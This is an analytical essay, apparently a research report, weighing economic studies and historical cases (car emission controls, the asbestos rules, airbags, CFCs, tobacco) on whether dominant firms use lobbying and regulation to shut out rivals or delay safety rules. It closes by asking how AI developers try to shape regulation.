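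In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, large increases in regulation had little effect on the profits of established firms. In the most recent decade of the data, such increases were followed by a rise in profit margins of about 4 percentage points, when the average margin was around 13 per cent. This seems to fit Stigler's theory, but the evidence comes from few events. In the main version of their test, Gutiérrez and Philippon used only the industry with the largest increase in regulation each year, or about ten cases per decade.

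It is also hard to tell whether lobbying causes the harm, because large firms might lobby to protect themselves from burdensome rules that regulators were going to add anyway. To separate the two possibilities, the economists looked at lobbying that followed a rise in established firms' cash flow, reasoning that firms with more cash can hire more lobbyists whatever regulators are planning. This lobbying, too, was followed by slower growth in the number of firms, especially small ones. But a company with spare cash can also cut its prices, open new branches or buy its competitors, and any of these could hurt small firms without lobbying. Gutiérrez and Philippon accept that the method can't rule out every other explanation, yet they conclude that lobbying and regulation "have caused free entry to fail", which is more than their evidence can support.

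### Is regulation really to blame?

Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) had already used RegData and reached a different conclusion. In *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, they tried to explain why fewer Americans were starting businesses. New workplaces fell from 13.7 per cent of all US workplaces in 1980 to 11.7 per cent just before the 2008 recession. If federal regulation were responsible, start-ups should have declined most in the industries where rules increased fastest.

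They tracked 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, controlling for changes that affected the whole economy. Regulation had no significant relationship with start-ups, job creation or job losses, even when they allowed two years for new rules to take effect. They also ran two checks that did not use RegData, and found that business activity had slowed in both growing and shrinking industries. Both economists had expected regulation to matter a great deal, which makes their result more credible.

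The study found no significant effect of regulation on start-ups, but its main estimate has a wide margin of error. Converted into the effect of doubling an industry's regulation, the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point in the start-up rate to a rise of nearly 2. A 1-point fall would be half of the decline in the start-up rate between 1980 and the recession. The study therefore counts against the idea that regulation was the main cause of the decline, but it doesn't rule out a moderate contribution.

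Gutiérrez and Philippon think the two studies disagree because regulation affects small and large firms differently. When they pooled all firms, they too found no significant effect. Goldschlag and Tabarrok did divide firms by size, and their only significant result was that large firms created more jobs as regulation grew. Their estimate for job creation in the smallest firms was too imprecise to be conclusive.

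*Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, attributes the conflicting results to different ways of measuring entrepreneurship. Once its analysis allows the effect of regulation to vary by industry and over time, heavier regulation is associated with fewer start-ups. This finding is fragile because it depends on how the analysis is done. Regulation probably burdens small firms more than large ones, but nobody has shown convincingly that it caused the economy-wide decline.

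RegData is also limited as a guide to safety because it counts a "must" in a rule about toxic waste the same as a "must" in a rule that protects a favoured company. It leaves out state and local law too. If a rule kept out ten firms and prevented a hundred deaths, these studies would count the harm from keeping out the firms but not the deaths prevented.

### Companies that employ politicians

Some Italian companies employ serving local politicians, which gives them a more direct connection to government than a lobbyist would. These politicians can be useful to a firm because local governments in Italy issue many of the permits and licences that businesses need. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018) combined company accounts, social security records, patents, election results and a national register of local politicians for 1993 to 2014. They counted a firm as connected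 in any year when it employed at least one municipal, provincial or regional politician.

On average, only 4.5 per cent of firms in an industry were politically connected, but they accounted for a third of employment. Market leaders relied more on politicians and less on innovation than their direct competitors did, which the economists call the "leadership paradox". Industries with more connected firms had fewer newcomers and lower productivity, and their newcomers were more likely to be connected than those in other industries.

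These correlations could arise in other ways. A large, old company in a declining industry might employ more politicians simply because it employs more people. Akcigit and colleagues looked at very close local elections to find out whether political power itself helps a business. Suppose two companies each employ a local politician before an election, and one politician's party narrowly wins while the other's narrowly loses. Bad weather or a late news story can decide a race that close, so companies on the winning and losing sides should be alike on average, except that those on the winning side now have an employee in the governing majority. If those companies then grow faster, political power is probably the reason.

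Companies on the winning side grew much faster than those on the losing side, but their productivity didn't improve any more. This is some of the best causal evidence that political power can make a company bigger without making it more productive. The politicians who worked for the companies also seem to have benefited, since they earned more than their co-workers, and the gap widened with their political rank.

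However, the close elections compare only companies that had politicians on their staff, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if no company did. The study's links between connections and innovation, and between connections and the entry of new firms, remain correlations. Connections might even do some good if they help a company get a permit in a month instead of a year, but they do harm when its competitors still have to wait the year. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, connections help a firm get around bureaucracy now but discourage competition and innovation later. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to national lobbying, because a town councillor on the payroll can do different things for a company than a lobbyist in Washington can.

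### Did Europe's privacy law help the largest companies?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an EU law that has limited how organisations use personal data since May 2018. Critics of technology regulation often cite it, arguing that it protected the companies it was supposed to restrain. It is a good test of the claim that protective rules favour large firms, because researchers were already recording what websites did when it took effect.

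Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising companies, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15 per cent. The websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained a larger share of a smaller market.

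In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. They also found that concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share. Websites that served visitors outside the EU cut their connections to suppliers too, even though they did not have to comply with the law.

The rise in concentration was greatest among suppliers that handled personal data, and it didn't come from the consent requests that websites began showing visitors. In an earlier version of their paper, Johnson and colleagues reported that websites facing larger penalties dropped more suppliers. Websites worried about fines probably kept the suppliers they trusted or could not do without, and dropped the rest.

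Johnson and colleagues report that by the end of 2018 the increase in concentration had faded except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. But the drop in the use of suppliers, which accounted for much of the gain in privacy, faded over the same months. The increase in concentration therefore lasted in the part of the market where the law probably had the most effect.

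The GDPR evidence supports the claim that a protective rule can favour large firms, at least for a time, but it does not show regulatory capture. Thousands of websites chose which suppliers to keep, and they would have had the same reasons to choose Google if it had never lobbied. Neither study examined whether the winners later used their larger market share to resist stricter privacy rules, which would have to be true for the entrenchment hypothesis to hold.

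### Does the richer side win?

Well-known cases of lobbying are a misleading sample, because people remember the scandals and the big victories. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) tried to find out what usually happens by asking Washington lobbyists, between 1999 and 2002, to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The answers gave 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

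Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of issues, the side that gave more in campaign contributions on 47 per cent, and the side with more former officials working for it on 55 per cent. None of these figures differs significantly from 50 per cent.

One reason is that rich and poor organisations often worked together. Telephone companies, for instance, paid for an entire campaign to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone service and recruited consumer groups to make it look more sympathetic, but the campaign failed. Another reason is that powerful groups attract powerful opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Policy changed on one of the seven issues where defenders of existing policy had far more resources, and on five of the twelve where the people seeking change did.

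The best predictor of the outcome was the existing policy, which usually stayed in place. Nothing had changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Baumgartner and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each side's chance of success within two years. In the table, a side with few resources is at the 20th percentile relative to its opponents, and a side with many is at the 80th.

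| Side | Few resources | Many resources | President's administration not opposed | Administration opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | 76% | 94% | 88% | 29% |
| Seeking change | 17% | 32% | 24% | 6% |

Resources helped both sides by similar amounts, 18 and 15 percentage points. But a poorly funded defender was more than twice as likely to succeed as a well-funded challenger. After four years, the benefit of extra resources had weakened for defenders and disappeared for challengers.

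The administration mattered more than money. AIDS campaigners backed a proposal to let African countries get cheap generic drugs. The pharmaceutical industry had more resources than the campaigners, and Congress dropped the proposal, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

Money could still do harm despite these results. Existing policy reflects decades of lobbying, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out, so a company that defends it may be defending rules it lobbied for long ago. Equal spending can also hide influence. If two sides spend $1 million each and nothing changes, either might have lost had it spent nothing. And by design, the sample includes only issues that somebody was lobbying on, so it would miss a safety rule that nobody proposed because everyone expected it to fail.

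### How small effects can pay well

The economist Karam Kang offers an explanation for why companies keep paying for lobbying even if it so rarely changes the outcome. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), Kang studied all 538 energy policies that members of the US Congress introduced outside spending bills in 2007 and 2008. Policies often move from one bill to another, so Kang used text-matching software to follow each one. Only 45 of them became law.

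Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by about 0.05 percentage points on average. The estimated return was still between 137 and 152 per cent, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to the industry groups concerned.

Lobbying can be profitable on average even if it rarely changes the result. Suppose a company spends $2 million on lobbying, which raises its chance of a $500 million gain by one percentage point. That increase is worth $5 million on average, so the company makes an average profit of $3 million, a return of 150 per cent. But the lobbying makes no difference in 99 cases out of 100, so anyone counting victories would conclude that it was useless.

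The real effects were much smaller than one percentage point, but the spending was also small relative to the stakes. The coal industry and the power companies that depended on it spent an average of about $292,000 lobbying on each policy, and the average policy was worth $802 million to them. At those figures, changing the odds by less than 0.04 percentage points is enough to cover the cost of lobbying.

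Kang could not observe these returns directly. Companies report their total lobbying spending but don't break it down by policy, so Kang inferred the amounts from a model in which groups keep spending until another dollar would bring in only a dollar. The model also estimated the value of each policy, and these estimates have some support. It put the average value of a renewable energy policy to that industry at $770 million, close to the $736 million average for 27 mostly renewable energy policies with published budgets.

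Kang warns that the results do not mean policy would be much the same without lobbying, because they cover only proposals already introduced in Congress. Companies may have more influence earlier, when politicians decide what to propose, and lobbying reports contain little about that stage.

### Blocking a rule and winning one

Both Washington studies suggest that stopping a policy is easier than passing one. A proposal has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, while its opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. They can also point to the uncertainty of any change. In Kang's main model, $3 million of lobbying could reduce a policy's chances by up to 1.2 percentage points but raise them by no more than 0.05. This gap is uncertain because the 1.2-point estimate has a wide margin of error and the difference disappears under another plausible version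 of the model.

A more direct example is the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, which would have been among the most comprehensive climate laws in US history but never passed. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research in *Nature Climate Change* that found lobbying by firms expecting to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms expecting to gain. This is only one bill, but it is one of the few cases in which researchers have measured lobbying against a law meant to prevent harm.

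Few binding rules on frontier AI exist, so the advantage of the status quo currently helps whoever opposes a new one. A developer that wants to avoid new rules therefore has an easier task than one that wants a law to keep out its rivals. The same advantage would protect a strict safety law once it had passed, because developers would then be the ones seeking change.

The evidence is strongest for the early links in the hypothesis. Companies lobby more after they merge, and in Italy political power made companies grow. The evidence is weaker on whether lobbying keeps competitors out, and economists using the same database disagree. There is very little evidence on safety. The researchers counted dollars, firms, jobs, patents and bills, but only the climate and privacy studies examined whether the rules protected anyone. No study followed a safety standard long enough to find out whether it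 improved more slowly because a few large companies dominated the industry.

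## When have dominant firms delayed safety rules, and when have they backed them?

Courts, historians and government auditors have tracked several safety rules for decades, recording how companies delayed them, how long the delays lasted, and why a market leader sometimes switched from opposing a rule to supporting it.

### Rivals that agreed not to compete on clean air

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls for cars. The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on the problem, as Time's *Autos* reported that week. The department alleged that they had used this cooperation to slow the work.

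Washington and fourteen other states filed their own suit the following year. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleges that the carmakers had shared their patents since July 1955, and that they agreed to appraise outside inventions jointly. If one of them licensed an outside device, the others were to get equally good terms. An inventor with a better device therefore faced something close to a single buyer, and no carmaker could gain an advantage over the others by licensing it. According to the states, the companies also agreed to restrict publicity about their research and to install new equipment only on a common date.

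The clearest example is positive crankcase ventilation, which sends leaking engine gases back to be burned. The states alleged that the carmakers could have fitted it nationwide for the 1962 model year, and that some were willing to. Instead, they agreed in 1961 to keep it off cars sold outside California until the 1963 models. Buyers who paid for the device would breathe the same air as everyone else, so a carmaker had little to gain from installing it early. But if one company had done so, regulators would have known that the others could too.

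No trial tested these allegations. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) records that a grand jury investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. The companies settled in October 1969 and refused to accept any clause admitting liability. In the private lawsuits that followed, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. The one-year delay to the crankcase device is therefore plausible but unproven, and nobody established how much delay the companies caused overall.

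The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let it expire. The judge approved this, then withdrew the approval because the department had not followed the legally required procedure. A modified judgment followed in November 1982.

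Forty years after the American lawsuit, German carmakers made their own agreement, which they later admitted. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. On 25 June 2009, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use tanks of 8 to 10 litres, enough for about 10,000 kilometres. According to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, they thought this would let most of their cars meet the legal standards. In 2011 they agreed to make the tanks even smaller. Each company then knew roughly how much AdBlue the others' cars could carry, and had little reason to fear that a rival would advertise a much cleaner diesel.

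The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates the conduct from June 2009 to October 2014. The companies' offence was limiting competition to clean exhaust "beyond regulatory requirements". Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that the Commission made no finding on whether the cars met those requirements. The companies treated the legal minimum as the most that any of them needed to do. CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion* reports their defence that they were trying to create a convenient way for customers to refill.

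Daimler revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million, after the Commission cut the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished collusion over technical development as a cartel, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021). Offering immunity to the first company to confess gives every member of a cartel a reason to report the others. But the fines came almost seven years after the conduct stopped, too late to shorten the delay.

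The Commission's competition department decided not to pursue some of the companies' other joint work. It accepted a standard filler neck for AdBlue, which helped drivers and did not make exhaust cleaning less effective. It also let them discuss a common position on future emission laws, as long as they did not use the discussion to coordinate what they sold. European officials therefore tolerated a kind of joint lobbying that the American settlement had restricted. Firms barred from agreeing to hold back a safety technology can still agree to ask legislators not to require it.

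### Chemicals that were already on sale

The law exempted most of chemical companies' products, so the companies did not need a secret agreement. Congress began debating the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1971 and passed it in 1976 after a long stalemate and several compromises, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. The act required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but let them keep selling existing ones without any safety test. Exempting existing products from a new requirement is called *grandfathering*.

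About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and Congress set no timetable for testing them. Before the EPA could order a test, it had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and exposure to it was substantial. Each order took two to ten years. In *Chemical Regulation* (2006), John Stephenson of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000. In thirty years it had banned or restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, though it had taken some action on more than 3,600 new ones.

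Asbestos was supposed to show that the EPA could use the law against an existing product. The link between asbestos and cancer was already well established when the agency announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, but it took ten years to issue one. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used the agency's archives to find out where the time went:

- From 1981 to 1983, under President Reagan's first EPA administrator, the agency tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the asbestos industry.
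- In 1984 it sent two draft rules to the White House budget office, which was supposed to review them within 60 days. After lobbying by the industry, the office held them for nearly two years and relented only when Congress investigated.
- After the EPA proposed a new rule in January 1986, it spent nearly three years on hearings, public comments and revisions. Its officials submitted to nine days of cross-examination.

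Together these took nearly seven of the ten years. The scientific work, which politicians later blamed for the delay, took much less.

The EPA banned most asbestos products in July 1989. Manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court overturned the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (5th Cir. 1991). The agency had estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or very roughly $2 million to $5 million a life. The judges objected that the EPA had not properly considered less burdensome options and had revealed an important method of estimating exposure only after the hearings ended. Nakayama (1992) defended the ruling as an example of courts preventing wasteful regulation.

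The EPA shared responsibility with industry for this failure. Rothschild found that EPA officials had left risks to the general public and some known illnesses out of their analysis and assumed that protective equipment would work. They also refused on principle to put a monetary value on the lives saved. Preventing even the few deaths they counted would have justified the cost under the standard methods of the time. The EPA never reissued the rule, and it did not try to ban another existing chemical until Congress changed the law in 2016.

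The existing law eventually became less attractive to the industry because states were passing their own laws on chemical hazards, more than 1,100 by the 2010s. Manufacturers could not easily make a different product for each state, so a strict rule in one state often changed what people could buy in the others. Chemical companies began asking for a single national system, and Republicans who had resisted reform became willing to negotiate.

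Under the resulting law, the EPA must decide whether a chemical is dangerous without considering the cost of restricting it. In return, Democrats accepted broader *preemption*, the power of federal law to displace state law. If the EPA finds that a particular use poses no unreasonable risk, states may no longer restrict that use, although restrictions from before April 2016 survive. An early draft that the industry supported would have blocked new state rules on a high-priority chemical as soon as the EPA started studying it, so a slow federal review would have delayed state rules too. Rothschild thinks the Democrats still conceded too much, because they misunderstood why the asbestos ban had failed.

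The new law has produced bans, though slowly. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines. In 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. On 19 November 2026, the same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, dismissed every challenge to that ban in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). It ruled that none of the challengers had the right to sue, so it did not consider whether the EPA's evidence was good enough this time. Two months earlier, the court had thrown out the EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride, as Bergeson (2026) reports in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*. That rule had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses, according to Jones's *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (2026).

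It is uncertain how many deaths this delay caused. Rothschild cites an estimate that exposure at work still causes more than 40,000 asbestos deaths a year in the United States. But asbestos diseases take decades to develop, so many of those people inhaled the fibres before 1989, and a ban that year could not have saved them. The EPA's estimate of at most 202 lives is probably far too low for the reasons Rothschild gives, but the true figure is also far below 40,000 a year.

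### Airbags and a rule that kept changing

In 1969 the US Transportation Department proposed requiring cars to protect people who did not fasten their seat belts. Airbags or belts that closed automatically could do this, and in 1972 the department required one or the other in all cars built after August 1975. Carmakers fought the requirement in court and in Washington. White House tapes from April 1971 record Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, the two most senior executives at Ford, asking President Nixon for relief from safety rules. A federal appeals court upheld the basic requirement in 1972 but sent it back to the department because the specifications for the crash-test dummy were too vague.

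The regulator then made a mistake that helped the industry. As a temporary alternative to airbags, the 1972 rule let carmakers install a device that stopped the engine from starting until the front-seat occupants had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended the airbag rule because he feared a similar revolt. His successor restored it in 1977, to be phased in from the 1982 models. The Reagan administration abolished it in October 1981.

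By then nearly all carmakers planned to comply by installing automatic belts that drivers could detach and leave off, so the administration argued that the rule might save few lives. State Farm and other insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government should have considered requiring airbags instead. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag. The insurers were better placed to fight back than the people who would die in crashes, because they were fewer, had lawyers, and paid claims after accidents.

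A 1984 rule phased in automatic protection and covered all new cars by the 1990 model year, about fourteen years after the original deadline. By then Iacocca was running Chrysler, which made driver airbags standard on its American-built cars and advertised them. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

Carmakers were right about some of the risks. Early airbags killed some children and small adults, and later designs inflate less violently. In 1977, the government predicted that automatic protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It later estimated that frontal airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017, when far more people wore seat belts. Fourteen years at even that lower rate comes to tens of thousands of lives, but the delay's real toll was smaller because airbags would have spread gradually as people replaced their cars.

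### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are stable and do not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop if scientists showed that CFCs were dangerous, but spent the next decade arguing that scientists had not shown this. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and then did little more.

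DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s. The substitutes cost more to make, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal, and the company largely stopped looking around 1980. The lack of a rule therefore also delayed the technology that would have made complying with one cheaper.

In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. Scientists had reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica the year before. An environmental group had also sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, which raised the possibility of rules that would bind only American producers, whereas a treaty would also bind their European competitors. DuPont was also better prepared than most producers to develop and sell the more expensive substitutes once governments limited CFCs.

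The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. DuPont supported the protocol, but in early March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company said it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990 and brought the date forward in 1992.

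DuPont gained a market for its new products, and producers could charge more for CFCs while the limits made them scarce. Congress taxed ozone-depleting chemicals from 1990, partly to recover some of that windfall. The public gained much more, since scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. DuPont's self-interest probably influenced when it supported the treaty, but it did not make the treaty a bad one.

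### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and other tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour, finding that Congress had never given the FDA that power. Philip Morris then broke with the rest of the industry and asked Congress to let the FDA regulate tobacco. It worked on a bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of its best-known opponents, and the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act became law in June 2009.

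Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States. Its largest competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's best-selling brand. The law restricted advertising, which smaller brands needed more than Marlboro did. It also let products on sale in February 2007 stay on the market, while new ones needed the FDA's permission or had to be substantially equivalent to an older product. This grandfathering closely resembles the exemption in the 1976 chemicals law, and it suited Philip Morris, which had the most popular existing products.

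Philip Morris also wanted respectability, and approval from health groups and a federal regulator might help its reputation. The largest cigarette makers had agreed in 1998 to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years, and smokers were suing them too. Fear of liability may have led Philip Morris to negotiate, but the Act explicitly left smokers' right to sue unchanged.

Health groups got much of what they wanted. The FDA can now set standards for what cigarettes contain, and states can still tax tobacco and restrict its sale. But the Act bars the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring that they contain no nicotine. It banned most flavours but left menthol for the FDA to consider later. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, thirteen years after the law passed, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

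The law's effect on health is hard to measure because smoking had been declining for decades before 2009 and continued to decline afterwards. Taxes, indoor smoking bans and e-cigarettes all contributed to the decline. Of the cases here, this one best fits Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists, because a dominant company and sincere campaigners supported the same bill for different reasons. The campaigners could reasonably prefer a law that favoured Marlboro to no federal law.

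### What separated support from obstruction

The periods in the table start from different events, such as a deadline, a scientific warning or an overturned rule, so they show how long each dispute lasted but cannot be used to rank the companies' behaviour.

| Case | Market structure | Tactic | Length of delay | What broke the deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog devices | Four US carmakers | Alleged agreement not to compete | One year alleged for one device; agreement alleged from 1953 to 1969 | Antitrust suit and government emission standards |
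| Diesel cleaning | Three German groups | Secret agreement on tank size | Five years | Unclear; the conduct ended in 2014, long before the fines of 2021 |
| Existing chemicals | Many producers with strong trade associations | Exemption, lobbying and lawsuits | 40 years to reform; 35 between the two asbestos bans | State laws that made a national system attractive |
| Airbags | A few large carmakers | Lawsuits and repeated changes to the rule | 14 years after the first firm deadline | Insurers' lawsuit, then competition |
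| CFCs | A few large producers, led by DuPont | Opposition until 1986, then support for a treaty | 13 years from warning to treaty | New evidence, the threat of US-only rules, and substitutes |
| Tobacco | A few firms, one with half the market | Lawsuit, then the leader's support for a law | 13 years from the FDA's claim to the Act | Philip Morris's alliance with health groups |

Having the technology to comply with a rule doesn't always lead firms to support it. American carmakers apparently had the crankcase device, German carmakers could have fitted bigger tanks, and General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. DuPont could profit from limits on CFCs because they created customers for its substitutes, whereas every carmaker would have paid for much the same equipment and gained nothing over the others. An AI developer that already runs expensive safety tests might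 likewise support a law that makes its rivals run them, but we can't tell from its tests alone whether it would support a stricter law that it has not yet prepared for.

The threat of many different rules has a better record of getting firms to back regulation. Chemical companies accepted reform when the alternative was a growing set of state laws, and DuPont preferred a treaty to rules that applied only to American companies. In both cases, the industry wanted a uniform rule only after someone had regulated or credibly threatened to. The chemical industry then won limits on the states that had pushed it into negotiating. If those limits had been in place earlier, the industry would have faced less pressure to accept reform.

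Market concentration doesn't clearly separate the firms that delayed safety rules from those that backed them. The alleged smog agreement and the diesel cartel arose in markets with a few large firms, but the two companies that backed regulation also operated in such markets. The longest delay came in the chemical industry, which had many producers. Having few competitors probably made it easier to keep an agreement secret, while the chemical industry didn't need secrecy because it could rely on an exemption written into law. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a less concentrated industry would not necessarily have accepted safety rules sooner.

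### Cases that nobody remembers

All six cases are famous because something dramatic happened, and few people write histories of companies that obeyed an order, so the cases are a poor guide to how often companies delay rules. The chemicals law also has a more routine history. By 2006, companies had withdrawn more than 1,700 proposals for new chemicals, in some cases after the EPA said it was likely to impose controls. The agency had ordered workplace protections or tests for over 1,300 others. Under a voluntary programme, the industry had also begun providing data on most of about 2,800 widely used chemicals, though for over 200 of them no company had volunteered.

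Some successful obstruction must also have escaped notice. The European Commission learned of the diesel agreement because Daimler confessed, and it took a congressional investigation to expose how the White House budget office had held up the asbestos rules. A company that persuades an official not to propose a rule may leave no record. Nobody knows whether, on balance, the known cases overstate how common obstruction is, because they leave out ordinary compliance, or understate it, because they leave out undiscovered delay.

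## How do AI developers try to shape regulation, and does it work?

Critics accuse some AI developers of seeking heavy regulation to shut out rivals, and others of seeking weak regulation or none. Both accusations can be true of different companies, or of one company in different years, but they predict different behaviour. A developer that wants protection from rivals should support licences and costly tests, preferably ones it already passes, while one that wants to avoid regulation should oppose tests, audits and liability even when its rivals would bear the same costs.

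### Do developers want rules that keep rivals out?

The best-known example of a developer asking for heavy rules is from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. He added that the rules should not hold back small companies, open models or researchers, but many investors and open-model developers suspected that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. The suspicion has lasted, and *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), a newspaper column, argues that big companies have no need to capture AI regulation because they originated it.

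The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that powerful organisations could use AI safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. The abstract, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, adds that few people have examined this danger in detail. *Law Proofing the Future* takes its list of conditions that favour capture from Metcalf. Safety rules are also popular, which makes them a convenient way for a company to pursue other goals. But Metcalf's argument is about how easily someone could capture these rules, and it does not show that anyone has tried.

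Developers' requests since 2023 mostly don't fit the accusation that they seek regulation to keep out competitors. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be disastrous. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that would shield them from competition, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. Only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One interviewee, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

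The economist has a point. If training a competitive model costs a billion dollars, a safety test costing a few million will not decide who enters the market. Legislators have also tended to exempt small companies, so the newcomers most likely to face the new rules are firms as rich as xAI or Meta. A licensing requirement could keep even rich newcomers out, because an agency could refuse a licence or take a year to grant it, but no large developer is now known to be campaigning for such a requirement.

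Some interviewees described a milder form of self-interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then avoids new compliance costs, while its competitors have to catch up. Such a law would raise safety standards at less careful companies, but it would give the large company a reason to oppose anything stricter than its current practice.

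### What experts and news reports describe

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who worked on AI policy. They asked which channels of influence mattered most. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
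| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research or supplying the computing power for it |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding unfavourable facts and publicising favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for engineers and chief executives |
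| Media capture | 7 | Sponsoring articles and media events |

Agenda-setting came first partly because it happens before there is a bill to fight over. Interviewees described companies telling officials that the United States had to avoid regulating AI to win a race with China. An AI ethics researcher said that a heavy focus on text and image generation leads people to ignore other uses, such as policing and surveillance. The former congressional staffer said that companies also like to argue about technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. But officials need technical advice to write workable rules, and Wei and colleagues accept that industry must provide some of it.

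Most interviewees thought that industry had not yet captured US policy, but many worried about how much influence it had, and they mainly feared weak rules or none. These opinions are informed, but Wei and colleagues' sample was small and non-random, and the interviews predate most of the important American fights over AI law.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) give a more alarming account in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common types involved shaping public debate, or breaking and stretching laws such as those on copyright and privacy. The most frequent justification, present in 16 per cent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

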